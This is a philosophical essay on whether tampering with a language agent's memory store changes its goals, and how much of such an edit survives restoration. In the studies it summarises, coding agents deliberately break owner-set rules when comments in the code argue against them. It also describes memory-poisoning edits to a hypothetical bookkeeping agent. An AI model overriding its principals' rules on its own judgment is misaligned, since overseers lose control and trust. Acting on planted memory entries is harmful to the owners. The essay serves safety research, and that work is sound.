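One answer is that the agent still cares about people and only applies that value differently, because it now believes some AIs are people. On this view, its desire to help those AIs is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a realizer desire, which is a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one already wants. For example, someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to shout at a noisy neighbor, because holding back is a way of being tolerant. In the same way, the agent wants to help those AIs because that would count as helping people. If it stopped believing they were people,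 it would stop wanting to help them but would still care about people.

The opposite answer is that the value itself has changed, because goals that would be satisfied by different things are different goals. Someone who wants to drink a cup of tea and someone who only wants to own one have different desires, even if both would say they want tea. A world in which humans do well and animals suffer could have satisfied the agent's old goal but wouldn't satisfy the new one.

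The disagreement depends on what "people" meant to the agent before. If it meant any being with certain features, such as the ability to suffer, then the agent has learned more about which beings have them, and the first answer is right. If it meant human beings, the agent has replaced one goal with another described by the same word. A tester could try to persuade the agent that AIs lack the relevant feature and see whether it stops counting them as people. But no procedure can establish who counts as a person the way an audit can establish an error rate. That is partly a decision about where to draw the line, and an agent that draws it somewhere else has arguably changed its values already.

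Herd also gives two examples of people, which are easier to classify. A child who learns that lying gets results has found a new means to the same ends, so only an instrumental goal has changed. A child who becomes vegetarian on learning that meat comes from killing animals may have cared about animals all along. Herd treats goals and values as interchangeable, which is reasonable for an argument about effects. The agent that now counts AIs as people will behave the same way whether it changed its beliefs about AIs or its criteria for who counts as a person. But someone who wants to reverse the change needs to know which it was, because giving the agent new facts about AIs may not help if its criteria have changed.

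A change of this kind could also make the three-way test give the wrong result. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's goal is to protect the firm, and it stores the conclusion that the firm includes its regular suppliers. Late payment hurts suppliers, so the weight it gives to delay rises from 2 to 6. It now skips the check at an error rate of 5%, because 5 is less than 6, and resumes it at 8%. Copy A also resumes the check at 8%, so a tester who tried only 8% and 50% would wrongly conclude that the agent had been mistaken about the error rate. Asking the agent for its estimate would reveal the tester's error, because the agent has believed the correct figure of 5% throughout.

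### Leonard's note to himself

In the film *Memento* (2000), the person who makes the edit is also its victim. Leonard Shelby can't form new long-term memories after a blow to the head, so he relies on notes, photographs and tattoos to hunt "John G," the man he believes raped and murdered his wife. Teddy, an undercover policeman, tells Leonard that he killed the attacker a year ago and has forgotten. Leonard burns the photograph that recorded the killing, writes himself a note not to trust Teddy, and arranges to have Teddy's license plate number tattooed on his body as a clue to John G. He then forgets doing so, follows the clues and kills Teddy.

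By the definitions above, the edit changed Leonard's belief about whom to kill and left his aim of revenge the same. If someone had convinced him at the last moment that Teddy was not John G, he would presumably have put the gun away. The film doesn't show this, but Leonard does check whether the license plate belongs to a John G before he acts. Wanting to kill Teddy was a realizer desire, because Leonard thought the killing would be his revenge.

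As in Herd's example, a new belief makes an old description apply to someone different. But there is a fact about who attacked Leonard's wife, and the note is wrong about it, so it is much clearer here that Leonard has the same goal and is only applying it to a different person.

The goals of the Leonard who wrote the note are harder to identify. In *Memento*, a philosopher's chapter on the film, Kania (2009) considers the suggestion that Leonard must have wanted to kill Teddy, or he wouldn't have set himself up to do it. Kania points out that Leonard could have shot Teddy on the spot, or written a note about what Teddy had really done.

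The test of a guaranteed outcome suggests another explanation. If Teddy is telling the truth, Leonard has already had his revenge and would have no reason to go on if that were all he wanted. But he destroys the evidence and gives himself a new target, which suggests that at that moment he wants the search itself, or the sense of purpose it gives him. Kania considers the film ambiguous about several of its central facts, so Leonard may not believe Teddy. If he does, he writes the note to keep the search going, but later acts on it to get revenge.

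Leonard's wish for revenge also has a source that changing his notes can't affect. He still remembers his life before the injury, and Kania observes that his emotions seem to persist even when he has forgotten their causes. An AI agent has no such memories outside its weights and files, and the files may contain some of its goals as well as facts.

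## Does editing the store change the agent's goals?

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's store begins with the line "Your purpose is to keep the firm's accounts accurate." Overnight, someone replaces it with "Your purpose is to get suppliers paid as quickly as possible." The agent then skips purchase orders, chases managers for signatures and switches to a faster payment service when one becomes available. It has found several ways to get suppliers paid sooner, so this looks like a new goal and not just a habit. But the model hasn't changed, and perhaps its goal all along was to follow its instructions.

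### The argument

The case for a change of goal runs as follows.

1. A goal is whatever state plays the goal role, which is to guide the agent's choices towards an outcome across changing circumstances and beliefs.
2. In some agents, a stored entry plays that role.
3. The agent is the model together with its store, not the model alone.
4. Therefore, replacing that entry with one that names a different outcome replaces one of the agent's goals.

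Without the third premise, the new line might influence the agent only from outside, as a sign on the office wall might influence a human bookkeeper. The conclusion covers goals of every kind, so it applies to the agent's values only if the agent pursues the named outcome for its own sake.

The first premise is a form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. One objection uses Warren Quinn's 1993 example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees no value in doing so and it has no connection with anything else he cares about. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, Patrick Butlin (2024) concludes that representing a goal isn't enough for having a desire. He says the system must also use the state in practical reasoning, and must acquire and revise its desires through processes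 that tend to make them fit together. For example, frustration might lead it to give up a desire that clashes with the others. Editing the agent's memory between sessions doesn't involve a process of this kind.

The Radioman case is a good reason to doubt that everything that plays the role of a goal is a desire in the full sense, the kind that gives someone a reason to act or makes their life go better when satisfied. But knowing Radioman's goal still lets us predict that he will find a way to turn the radio on. The argument depends only on goals in this weaker sense, and Butlin accepts that some language agents represent goals and act on them.

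### Goals stored as sentences

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) provides the main support for the second premise. It describes agents whose files contain sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program gives each sentence its role by determining how the model will use it. For instance, it records an observation among the beliefs and later prompts the model for a plan based on the stored beliefs and desires. The argument requires only that the agents behave as though these were real mental states, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't assume that they are.

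Their example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each starts with a written backstory that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program stores what the agent observes, and the model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and plans the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

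Researchers used rewards to train an older kind of agent to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it collected keys as though they were valuable in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent with the written goal of opening chests would collect only as many keys as it needed. If so, the sentence functions as the agent's goal, because the agent pursues other things only while they help achieve it. Their paper doesn't test this prediction.

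The test for whether an entry plays the goal role has to be stricter than the swap test for self-description files, which looks for any difference in behavior. Suppose entry D names outcome G and entry D′ names outcome G′. The entry plays the goal role if, across a wide range of situations, the agent tends to choose what it believes will bring about G when it has D, and G′ when it has D′. Oracle's file on Moltbook easily passed the swap test, but that doesn't show that the file gave Oracle an outcome to pursue.

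Researchers could also look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established way to attribute goals to agents, and argue that observing behavior alone isn't enough. They studied a language model agent that had to reach a target square on a grid, and decoded a rough map from its activations. The map included the positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it.

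This suggests a more precise version of the second premise. A stored sentence affects a choice only by producing activations once it is in the context. Human goals are similar, since someone saving for a house has that goal all year but thinks about it only now and then. On this view, the goal persists as the stored entry and becomes active when the entry produces activations.

### What if the words mislead?

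A program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it before the model reads it. The file would contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk," but the model would receive an instruction to write the poem. Anyone who read the file would attribute the wrong goal to the agent. Critics have used this case to argue that English words in a store need not mean what they appear to mean.

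The two philosophers reply that their claim never depended on the words having their ordinary meaning. Each agent's program determines how the stored text translates into the role it plays, and someone who knows the program can work out that translation. In most agents the model acts on the stored sentence as written, while in the inverted agent it acts on the sentence's negation. The agent in the example therefore has a plan to write the poem.

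This answers the objection. It also shows that an edit matters because of how it changes the role, whatever its wording. If an attacker inserted "Pay every invoice on sight" into the memory of an agent whose program inverts stored instructions, the model would receive an instruction not to pay invoices on sight.

But the program's code shows only what text the model receives, and the weights determine what the model does with it. On Moltbook, for example, two agents seemed to ignore a rule to be brief. Liu and colleagues found that the surrounding instructions can cancel an entry's effect, so T is not always as simple as a negation either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are therefore too optimistic when they claim that we can determine a language agent's goal by looking at its stored beliefs and desires. The second premise is probably true of some entries in some agents, but we need experimental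 evidence for each case.

### One lasting goal in the model

The rival view is that the goal is in the weights. Language models behave very differently after small changes in wording, which makes it hard to see them as pursuing any single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the rival view as a response to this problem. On this view, the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behavior in different conversations. Another possibility is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own desires, so a model asked to play chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

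If the model always wants to please the user, the new purpose line doesn't change its final goal. The model only learns from it that fast payment would now please the firm, so fast payment becomes an instrumental goal. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced similar responses, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative, and asks whether we should assume the same of models.

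On one variant of this view, the model's goal is to play whatever character the context describes. Training on human writing teaches a model to infer what a writer believes and wants, because this helps it predict the next words. If the file describes a bookkeeper who cares about speed, the model does what such a bookkeeper would do. Editing the file would then change the character but not the model's goal, just as an actor's own goals stay the same when they play Hamlet on Monday and Iago on Tuesday.

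*Do LLMs Have Desires?* provides some evidence for this kind of view. Models report consistent preferences when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives. But the study found that models did not produce better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. The quality of their work did change when the prompt included an instruction to try hard, a role to play or signs that the task was harmful. This fits a model that responds to instructions and roles more than to outcomes, although following instructions can't fully explain the results, because a sign of harm is not an instruction. The models may also have doubted that their work would save anyone.

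The best reply to the one-goal view is that it describes the same system at another level. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to an agent's cerebral cortex, and they distinguish a person's beliefs and desires from the brain processes that make them effective. Some process in a parent's brain turns their strongest desire into action, but it doesn't follow that the parent's only final goal is to do what they most desire, or that they care for their children only as a means to that goal. Similarly, the model's tendency to act on stored purposes may be what enables the agent to have purposes, rather than a further purpose behind them.

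Whether this reply works depends on how selective the tendency is. If the model would carry out any purpose line equally well, the two views predict the same behavior after every edit and differ only in how they describe it. But if the weights make the model favor some outcomes over others whatever the file contains, that tendency itself fits the definition of a goal, and it would be the agent's goal because the weights are part of the agent. Editing the file could still replace one goal, but the new one would have to compete with goals in the weights, which the edit wouldn't change.

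Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an extreme version of this possibility, in which an advanced model has its own goals and secretly serves them while planning a Valentine's Day party. They think this would be difficult because the model doesn't know that its output controls an agent, and because it could pursue a long plan only by storing it in memory that people can read. The first reason no longer applies to many agents. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, for example, describes the model's memory files to it. The second reason applies to plans but not to goals, because a goal in the weights is present at the start of every session without being stored in memory.

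### Coding agents with conflicting values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained values resist stored instructions. They ran coding agents in OpenCode, an open-source program that loads an AGENTS.md file into the system prompt. The file contained a strict rule that favored one value over another. For example, one version required the agent to send complete user records to a data system without anonymizing them, with the explanation that a data agreement authorized this. The opposite version required it to anonymize every record.

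There were three pairs of values.

| Values in conflict | Rule that favors the first value | Rule that favors the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send raw user records | Anonymize all user records |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

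In each run, the agent received twelve programming requests in random order. Half the experiments used an ordinary codebase. In the other half, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a friendly tip from a colleague to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical violation. The researchers ran each experiment ten times each with GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They detected violations with automatic pattern matching, for instance by checking whether the code set anonymization to true or false. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, separately judged whether each violation was deliberate.

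GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to send raw records when no comments opposed it, but broke it almost every time when comments favored privacy. Haiku 4.5 also moved strongly towards privacy under pressure. In the efficiency experiment, GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the rule to rely on the earlier login check, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The judge found the same pattern of deliberate violations. Both models also increasingly refused to write passwords into the code as comments warned them against it.

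Pressure in the opposite direction had little effect on these two models, which kept anonymizing records and protecting passwords when comments urged them not to. Grok Code Fast 1's only deliberate violations in the privacy experiments came when the file required anonymization and the comments argued for more useful data. In one case, it acknowledged the policy but overrode it, although the file allowed no exceptions.

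The agents abandoned the stored rule much more easily in response to arguments for privacy than to arguments for utility. This suggests that training left GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 with some preference for privacy and security, which competes with the stored rule. The difference also counts against a simple version of each view. It would be hard to explain if the stored rule were the agent's only goal, and a model whose only goal was to follow its instructions should have followed both rules about equally.

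The comments may not have been equally persuasive. A notice from auditors that takes effect immediately could convince an agent that AGENTS.md is out of date. An agent whose one lasting goal was to serve the company might then break the old rule for the company's sake. Regulators rarely demand less privacy, so an equally believable notice on the other side would be hard to write. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of causes was limited. A stronger test would match the comments for authority and urgency, or replace them with bare requests that give no reason. Still, the comments can't be the whole explanation, because Grok Code Fast 1 read the same ones and moved the other way on privacy.

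Without pressure, however, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any stored rule, even the rules that favored convenience or raw data. So an edit can override a trained preference as long as nothing brings up the reasons against the edit. The bookkeeping agent might follow its new purpose line for months, then go back to checking when an invoice arrives with a fraud warning.

Violations also tended to increase during a run, although the file stayed the same. By then the agent had seen more arguments, and perhaps more of its own earlier violations, which it could imitate. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in an earlier study, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agents pursued an instrumental goal for part of a simulation and were asked at the end to state the goal they were generally following. The longer the agents had pursued the instrumental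 goal, the further their answers departed from the goal in the system prompt. These answers generally matched their behavior. An agent's working goal can therefore change within a session while its written goal stays the same.

Replacing a memory entry can replace a goal, but the agent may also have goals in its weights, and its current context affects which goals prevail. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly note that training, system prompts and user instructions all shape an agent's behavior, with no clear order of priority among them.

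### Is the store part of the agent?

The third premise is true by stipulation, because the definition of an agent includes its store. That doesn't show that the goals belong to the whole system. An argument from the philosophy of mind gives a better reason to think they do.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical but mistakenly wrote down 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although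 nothing inside their heads differs.

Two agents with the same weights and different stores are like Otto and Twin Otto. The argument may be even stronger for the agents, because the same weights can run a careful bookkeeper at one firm and a hasty one at another on the same morning. If the agent were the model alone, this would be a single agent with opposite priorities. It is simpler to count two agents, distinguished by their stores.

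The store affects what the agent does only when the model's weights turn its contents into action, so one might object that only the model counts as the agent's mind. Clark answers a similar objection about the brain in *Memento's Revenge* (2010). If only the part that makes the final decision belonged to the mind, most of the brain might not qualify either, including a person's long-term memories. The self would shrink to a set of control processes without the knowledge and attitudes that guide them.

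Many philosophers reject the argument about Otto. Gertler thinks its more contentious part is the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, argues that the functionalism Clark relies on doesn't imply that the mind extends beyond the head. He also discusses Mark Sprevak's complaint that the argument would extend the mind absurdly far. But someone can deny that the notebook is part of Otto and still accept the third premise, because Otto's brain carries most of his life from one day to the next, whereas the model carries nothing over from its earlier sessions.

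The human case also differs because Otto's notebook holds beliefs. He could read "I love opera" in his own handwriting and feel nothing. Clark and Chalmers mention extended desire only in passing, suggesting that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favorite meals might be an example. A language agent may move more readily from reading about a goal to acting on it, but the coding experiments show that it doesn't do so automatically.

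### An entry that the agent never endorsed

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind, so that their account doesn't include every object he uses. The table shows how these features apply to two kinds of inserted entry.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | New purpose line, loaded every session | Planted approvals, found by search |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Present | Present only for invoices that bring up the records |
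| Its contents are easily available | Present, unless the program cuts the file short | Depends on how well retrieval works |
| He automatically endorses what he finds | Depends on the model and on what the line asks for | Likely if the model imitates the records |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did | Absent | Absent, although the records look like the agent's own work |

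An inserted entry therefore lacks the fourth feature. Clark and Chalmers ask what follows if someone has tampered with Otto's notebook, but they don't give a firm answer. They are confident that the first three features matter, but they call the fourth arguable because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They suggest that one could drop it.

Clark lists only the first three in the later paper. In reply to the worry that Otto first encountered notebooks as ordinary objects, he writes that a resource's current role matters, not its history. By that standard, a successful insertion gives the agent a new belief or goal immediately. He also writes that if Otto noticed the tampering and began to double-check his notes, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. For agents, this oddly implies that an undetected edit becomes part of the agent, while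 an edit that makes the agent suspicious could stop the whole store, including the genuine entries, from counting as part of it.

Another reason not to require past endorsement for having a goal is that the agent never endorsed the original purpose line either, because the owner wrote it before the agent's first session. Under a strict requirement, neither line would count as a goal, so the store would have contained no goal for the edit to replace. People also acquire many of their goals from their upbringing, long before they can consider them.

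#### Could long use make up for it?

After a year of work, the bookkeeping agent might have acted on the new purpose line in 250 sessions, but this wouldn't show that the goal had become its own. The agent is reset after every session, so each time it reads the line without remembering that it has accepted it before. This repeats the automatic endorsement that counts as Otto's third feature. The fourth feature is still missing, since the line remains only because an intruder wrote it and nobody removed it.

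The agent could supply part of what is missing if it had permission to edit the file. If it reviewed its purpose in session 100, considered alternatives and decided to keep the line, the line would then remain partly because the agent endorsed it. Similarly, a person might reconsider the religion they grew up with and decide to stay. The review might also satisfy some of Butlin's requirement, if the agent compares the line with its other goals and revises whatever doesn't fit. Frequent use by itself would not have this effect, because recalling a note isn't the same as judging it to be right. OpenClaw's dreaming process, for example, can promote a note because the agent has recalled it often.

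The agent reviews the line while the line is in its context, so the line can influence the review. An agent whose stated purpose is fast payment may judge fast payment to be a good purpose because it is the stated one. Strandberg and colleagues' experiments showed that false records of people's opinions can influence people in a similar way.

A fairer test would use a copy of the agent with the same weights and the store as it was before the edit. The tester would present the new line as a proposal and ask the copy whether to adopt it. Deleting the line from the current store wouldn't be enough, because the agent's notes from the past year would still reflect it. If the copy rejects the line and the current agent endorses it, the edit probably caused the endorsement.

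The current agent could still have the goal despite such a result, because it would still be choosing actions that lead to fast payment in new situations. The result would show that the agent's earlier values don't support the goal, which gives the owner a good reason not to defer to it. Past endorsement therefore seems more relevant to whether a goal is the agent's own in some deeper sense than to whether the agent has it.

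### Verdicts on the bookkeeping edits

The table lists the most natural verdict on each of the three original copies of the bookkeeping agent, assuming the edit worked as intended.

| Edit | If the model has one lasting goal | If an entry's current role is enough | If past endorsement is also necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A: false audit note | Same goal, wrong information | Same goals, new false belief | Same goals, and the note isn't yet the agent's own belief |
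| Copy B: errors matter little | Same final goal, lower priority for an instrumental one | New priority among its goals, and new values if the priority is final | No new priority of its own until it endorses the statement |
| Copy C: unchecked approvals | Same goal, new way of carrying it out | Same goals, new habit | Same goals, and the forged records aren't its own past |

None of the views implies that copy A's goals have changed. They differ most about copy B, especially if it accepts that the owner cares about errors and still gives them little weight. The agent is then knowingly acting against the goal of pleasing the owner, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that is its one lasting goal. They could reply that its goal is really to follow the file or play the character in it. That removes the conflict, but a goal that flexible doesn't predict what the agent will do until someone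 reads the file.

The verdict on copy C is less certain than it appears in the table. The twenty planted approvals would normally produce a habit, because they pair a type of invoice with a response and name no outcome to pursue. But the model may also infer from them that the bookkeeper it is playing doesn't care whether the accounts are right. The owner could test for this by giving copy C unrelated work, such as checking the payroll. If it does that carefully, the approvals have probably changed only how it handles invoices. If it is careless there too, and remains so when told that mistakes are common and costly, the approvals may have changed its priorities.

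## Whether undoing the edit restores the agent

Suppose the owner discovers the planted purpose line after a year and restores the original. If the planted line mattered only because the program loaded it every morning, the agent should start checking invoices again the next day. Stored text can carry goals between sessions. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a later session can take up a goal that an earlier session left in memory, even when the later session's prompt contains no such goal.

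But the agent also wrote new entries during that year, while the planted line was in view. Its memory now holds records of hundreds of payments made without a purchase order, a lesson that purchase orders cause delays, and perhaps a remark in its self-description about its speed. Replacing the planted line leaves these entries in place, so the edit can keep affecting the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such entries "persistent descendants".

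If the firm had fine-tuned the model on the year's logs, the resulting changes to its weights would remain even after every file was replaced. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore proposes separate procedures for removing information from an agent's memory and from its weights.

If the weights and instructions haven't changed, an owner who restored a full copy of the store from before the edit would get the old disposition back. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports a matching result for robots that act on stored history. Restoring a robot's saved memory reproduced its saved actions exactly. Any effect that remains must come from something the owner didn't restore, which could be something outside the store, such as the faster payment service the agent signed up for.

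### Tallam's restoration experiment

Hysteresis is the share of a change that remains after someone reverses its cause. If B₀ is a measure of behavior before the edit, B₁ the same measure with the edit in place, and B₂ the measure after restoration, then

H = (B₂ − B₀)/(B₁ − B₀)

A hysteresis score of 0 means that behavior returned fully to its starting point, and 1 means that it didn't return at all. Wu and Huang (2026) explain in *CrystalMem* that the term "hysteresis" comes from magnetism and describes systems whose state depends on their history as well as their present conditions. They cut agents' storage space in stages to a quarter of its original size and then restored it. Agents using four existing methods of trimming memory recovered only 71% to 89% of their earlier capability, because restoring the space didn't bring back the deleted entries.

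Tallam tested the opposite case, in which something unwanted might remain after the edit is undone. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited version called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. In the memory phase, users repeatedly rewarded the agent for speed and confidence, and the program selected which interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories.

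The agent answered five high-stakes questions with no clear answer, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. In the table, "edited trait" is how concise and decisive an answer was, and "match" is how well it fit the description in effect at the time.

| Self-description | Memories | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Match |
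|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

For the edited trait, the hysteresis is

H = (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4/5.0 = 0.68

About two thirds of the change remained after the original description was restored. The same calculation gives a remaining fraction of 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the result depends a good deal on the measure. The match score fell to 3.6, which means the restored description, which Tallam likens to a constitution, had only limited control over the agent.

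This experiment is very small, with one small model, five tasks and another model as judge. More seriously, no agent went through the same conversations with the original description in place. The users in those conversations asked for speed and confidence, so the memories might have made any agent brisker, even one with an unedited description. Dabas and colleagues found that notes about a user's tastes can shift an agent's choices without such an edit.

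Let x be the trait score that the missing agent would have received. The edit's lasting effect is then 5.4 − x, and its full effect, given the same conversations, is 7.0 − x. The corrected hysteresis is

H = (5.4 − x)/(7.0 − x)

If x were 2.0, the result would still be 0.68. If x were 4.0, it would be 1.4/3.0, or 0.47. If x were 5.4, it would be zero, and the experiment would show only that memories have effects of their own. A value of 2.0 is possible, because an agent with a cautious self-description might have stored fewer of the users' demands for speed. But the experiment can't show which of these values is correct.

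Tallam's follow-up used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It measured the distance between the embeddings of each answer and the original agent's answer, which required no judge. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the context could have produced these results.

Nothing else could have persisted under this design, because the "memories" were fifty short technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, and the edit had no influence on them. The restored agent received the same text that a never-edited agent with those fifty items would have received. The follow-up does show how much unrelated notes can affect an agent's answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally, 508 with the edited description alone, and 575 with the original description and the fifty items. The short stored answers apparently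 shortened the new ones almost as much as the edit had.

### A test with the missing control

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) included the comparison that Tallam's experiment lacks. They gave an agent a message containing a private code, had the program build a summary of its memory, and deleted the message. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. They then asked each agent directly for the code.

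With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the first agent produced the exact code in 68% of 200 cases and in 64% of another 200 built from different templates, while the matched agent never did. Since everything else was the same, the earlier exposure must explain the difference.

In a further test, no complete copy of the code survived, but the memory held its three parts in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three models still rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the program removed or rebuilt everything derived from the deleted message, recovery fell to zero.

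The design partly guaranteed the main result, because the program made each summary by joining the records word for word, so a copy always survived. A summary in the model's own words might have left the code out. Saleh and colleagues also didn't test an agent that kept the original message, so they can't calculate what share of the recoverable information survived deletion. Their experiment has a better control than Tallam's but doesn't yield a hysteresis ratio. It also tests recall of facts, and an agent that can still recite a code may not act any differently.

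### Errors that the agent writes again

An agent can also recreate a deleted entry from its own behavior. Suppose the bookkeeping agent stores the mistaken lesson that regular suppliers don't need a purchase order. It follows the lesson for a month, and the program records the payments. A model then summarises those records, without seeing the lesson, and reaches the same conclusion. Deleting the first lesson would leave the payment records and the second lesson in the store.

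Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The mistake shapes the agent's actions, and the agent later infers the same mistaken rule from the record of those actions. In the error propagation that Xiong and colleagues found, the agent instead copies a mistake directly from a record it retrieves.

The proposed alternative is a memory design called anti-persistence. The agent keeps records of what it did and how each task turned out, but not the rules it infers from them. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them, such as a pattern to imitate, a plan, or warnings drawn from failures. The program discards the guidance when the task ends and uses past results to choose which form to try next.

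The researchers compared four kinds of memory using three models and three sets of tasks, which covered household chores, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent did ten rounds of fifty training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. Average final success was 59.9% with anti-persistence, 53.5% when the agent stored and retrieved only raw records, 49.0% with only inferred rules, and 49.3% with both.

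A narrower test is more informative, because it changed only whether the program kept the guidance after use.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance made the agents worse in every case, but this doesn't show that errors were reproducing. The old guidance could have been a poor fit for new tasks. Another experiment makes that explanation credible. Success fell from 56% to 44% when the anti-persistence agent for shopping was given a set of skills that GPT-5.5 had screened. The set was fixed, so it couldn't have acquired new errors.

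To look for reproduction itself, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule to its ancestors, the stored rules that were in view when the agent produced the records behind it. They flagged a rule if success was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference in rates was 0.55. This association could arise even if no error passes between rules, because rules that the agent retrieves for hard tasks will tend to be flagged, and so will new rules drawn from the same tasks. The paper also doesn't give the group sizes, so it is hard to tell how reliable the largest difference is.

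*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) offers more direct evidence that old lessons distort new ones. On a series of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it kept rewriting its lessons and 76.6% when it kept only the raw records. Forbidding it to rewrite existing lessons recovered 6.8 points. Forbidding rewrites and also hiding the existing lessons when it wrote new ones recovered 26.8 points, so reading the old lessons must have been making the new ones worse. This influence is more direct than the one Wang and colleagues propose, because the model could see the old lessons as it wrote.

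A memory store can fill with errors without any continuing interference. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent could add records to a store but not erase them, and 99% of the store eventually became false. After the first step, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, based on what it had read. An owner who deleted only the initial error would have left almost all the false records in place.

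### What full restoration would require

The owner of the bookkeeping agent could mean two things by restoring it. The first is returning the agent to its state before the edit. Restoring a complete backup does this, but the agent loses a year of legitimate experience, including what it learned about new suppliers and changes in procedure. The second, which is much harder but probably what the owner wants, is producing the agent that would have existed if nobody had made the edit.

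*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that aims at the second kind of restoration. The system needs a complete record of which entries contributed to which others. When someone deletes or corrects an entry, the system withdraws everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. It then tries to rebuild those items from material that is still valid, and returns each one to use only if it passes a check. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) likewise defines deletion to cover both the chosen content and everything that followed from it.

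Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems and found that 70% to 94% of the items affected by a deletion, a correction or a change of tools stayed in use afterward. Their own procedure reduced this to zero, but its design guaranteed that result, because it withdraws every affected item and the test gave it a complete record of which items depended on which. The procedure was much less successful at rebuilding items. After deletions, it produced working replacements for 22% of the items it had marked for repair in one set of tasks and 5% in the other.

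Raw records make rebuilding easier. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) notes that a store with raw copies can recover a detail that a summary dropped, whereas repeated summarising compounds the losses. The owner may also have to search several places. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

Even a perfect record of which entries depend on which might not help much with a purpose line that the program loads every morning. The line was in the context whenever the agent acted or wrote a note, so everything the agent wrote that year could count as derived from it. Withdrawing all of that would return the store to its state in the old backup. To save more, the owner would have to judge which entries the line affected. A supplier's new address is probably safe to keep, but a note that the supplier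 is reliable may rest on invoices the agent never checked.

The payment records are harder to judge. They are accurate, and the firm needs them for its accounts, but the agent learns to skip the check when it uses them as worked examples. The owner could keep them in an archive that the agent doesn't retrieve from, or mark them as payments made under a false instruction. Neither would supply the records of careful checking that an unedited agent would have produced, because nobody checked those invoices.

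### A changed goal or a changed record?

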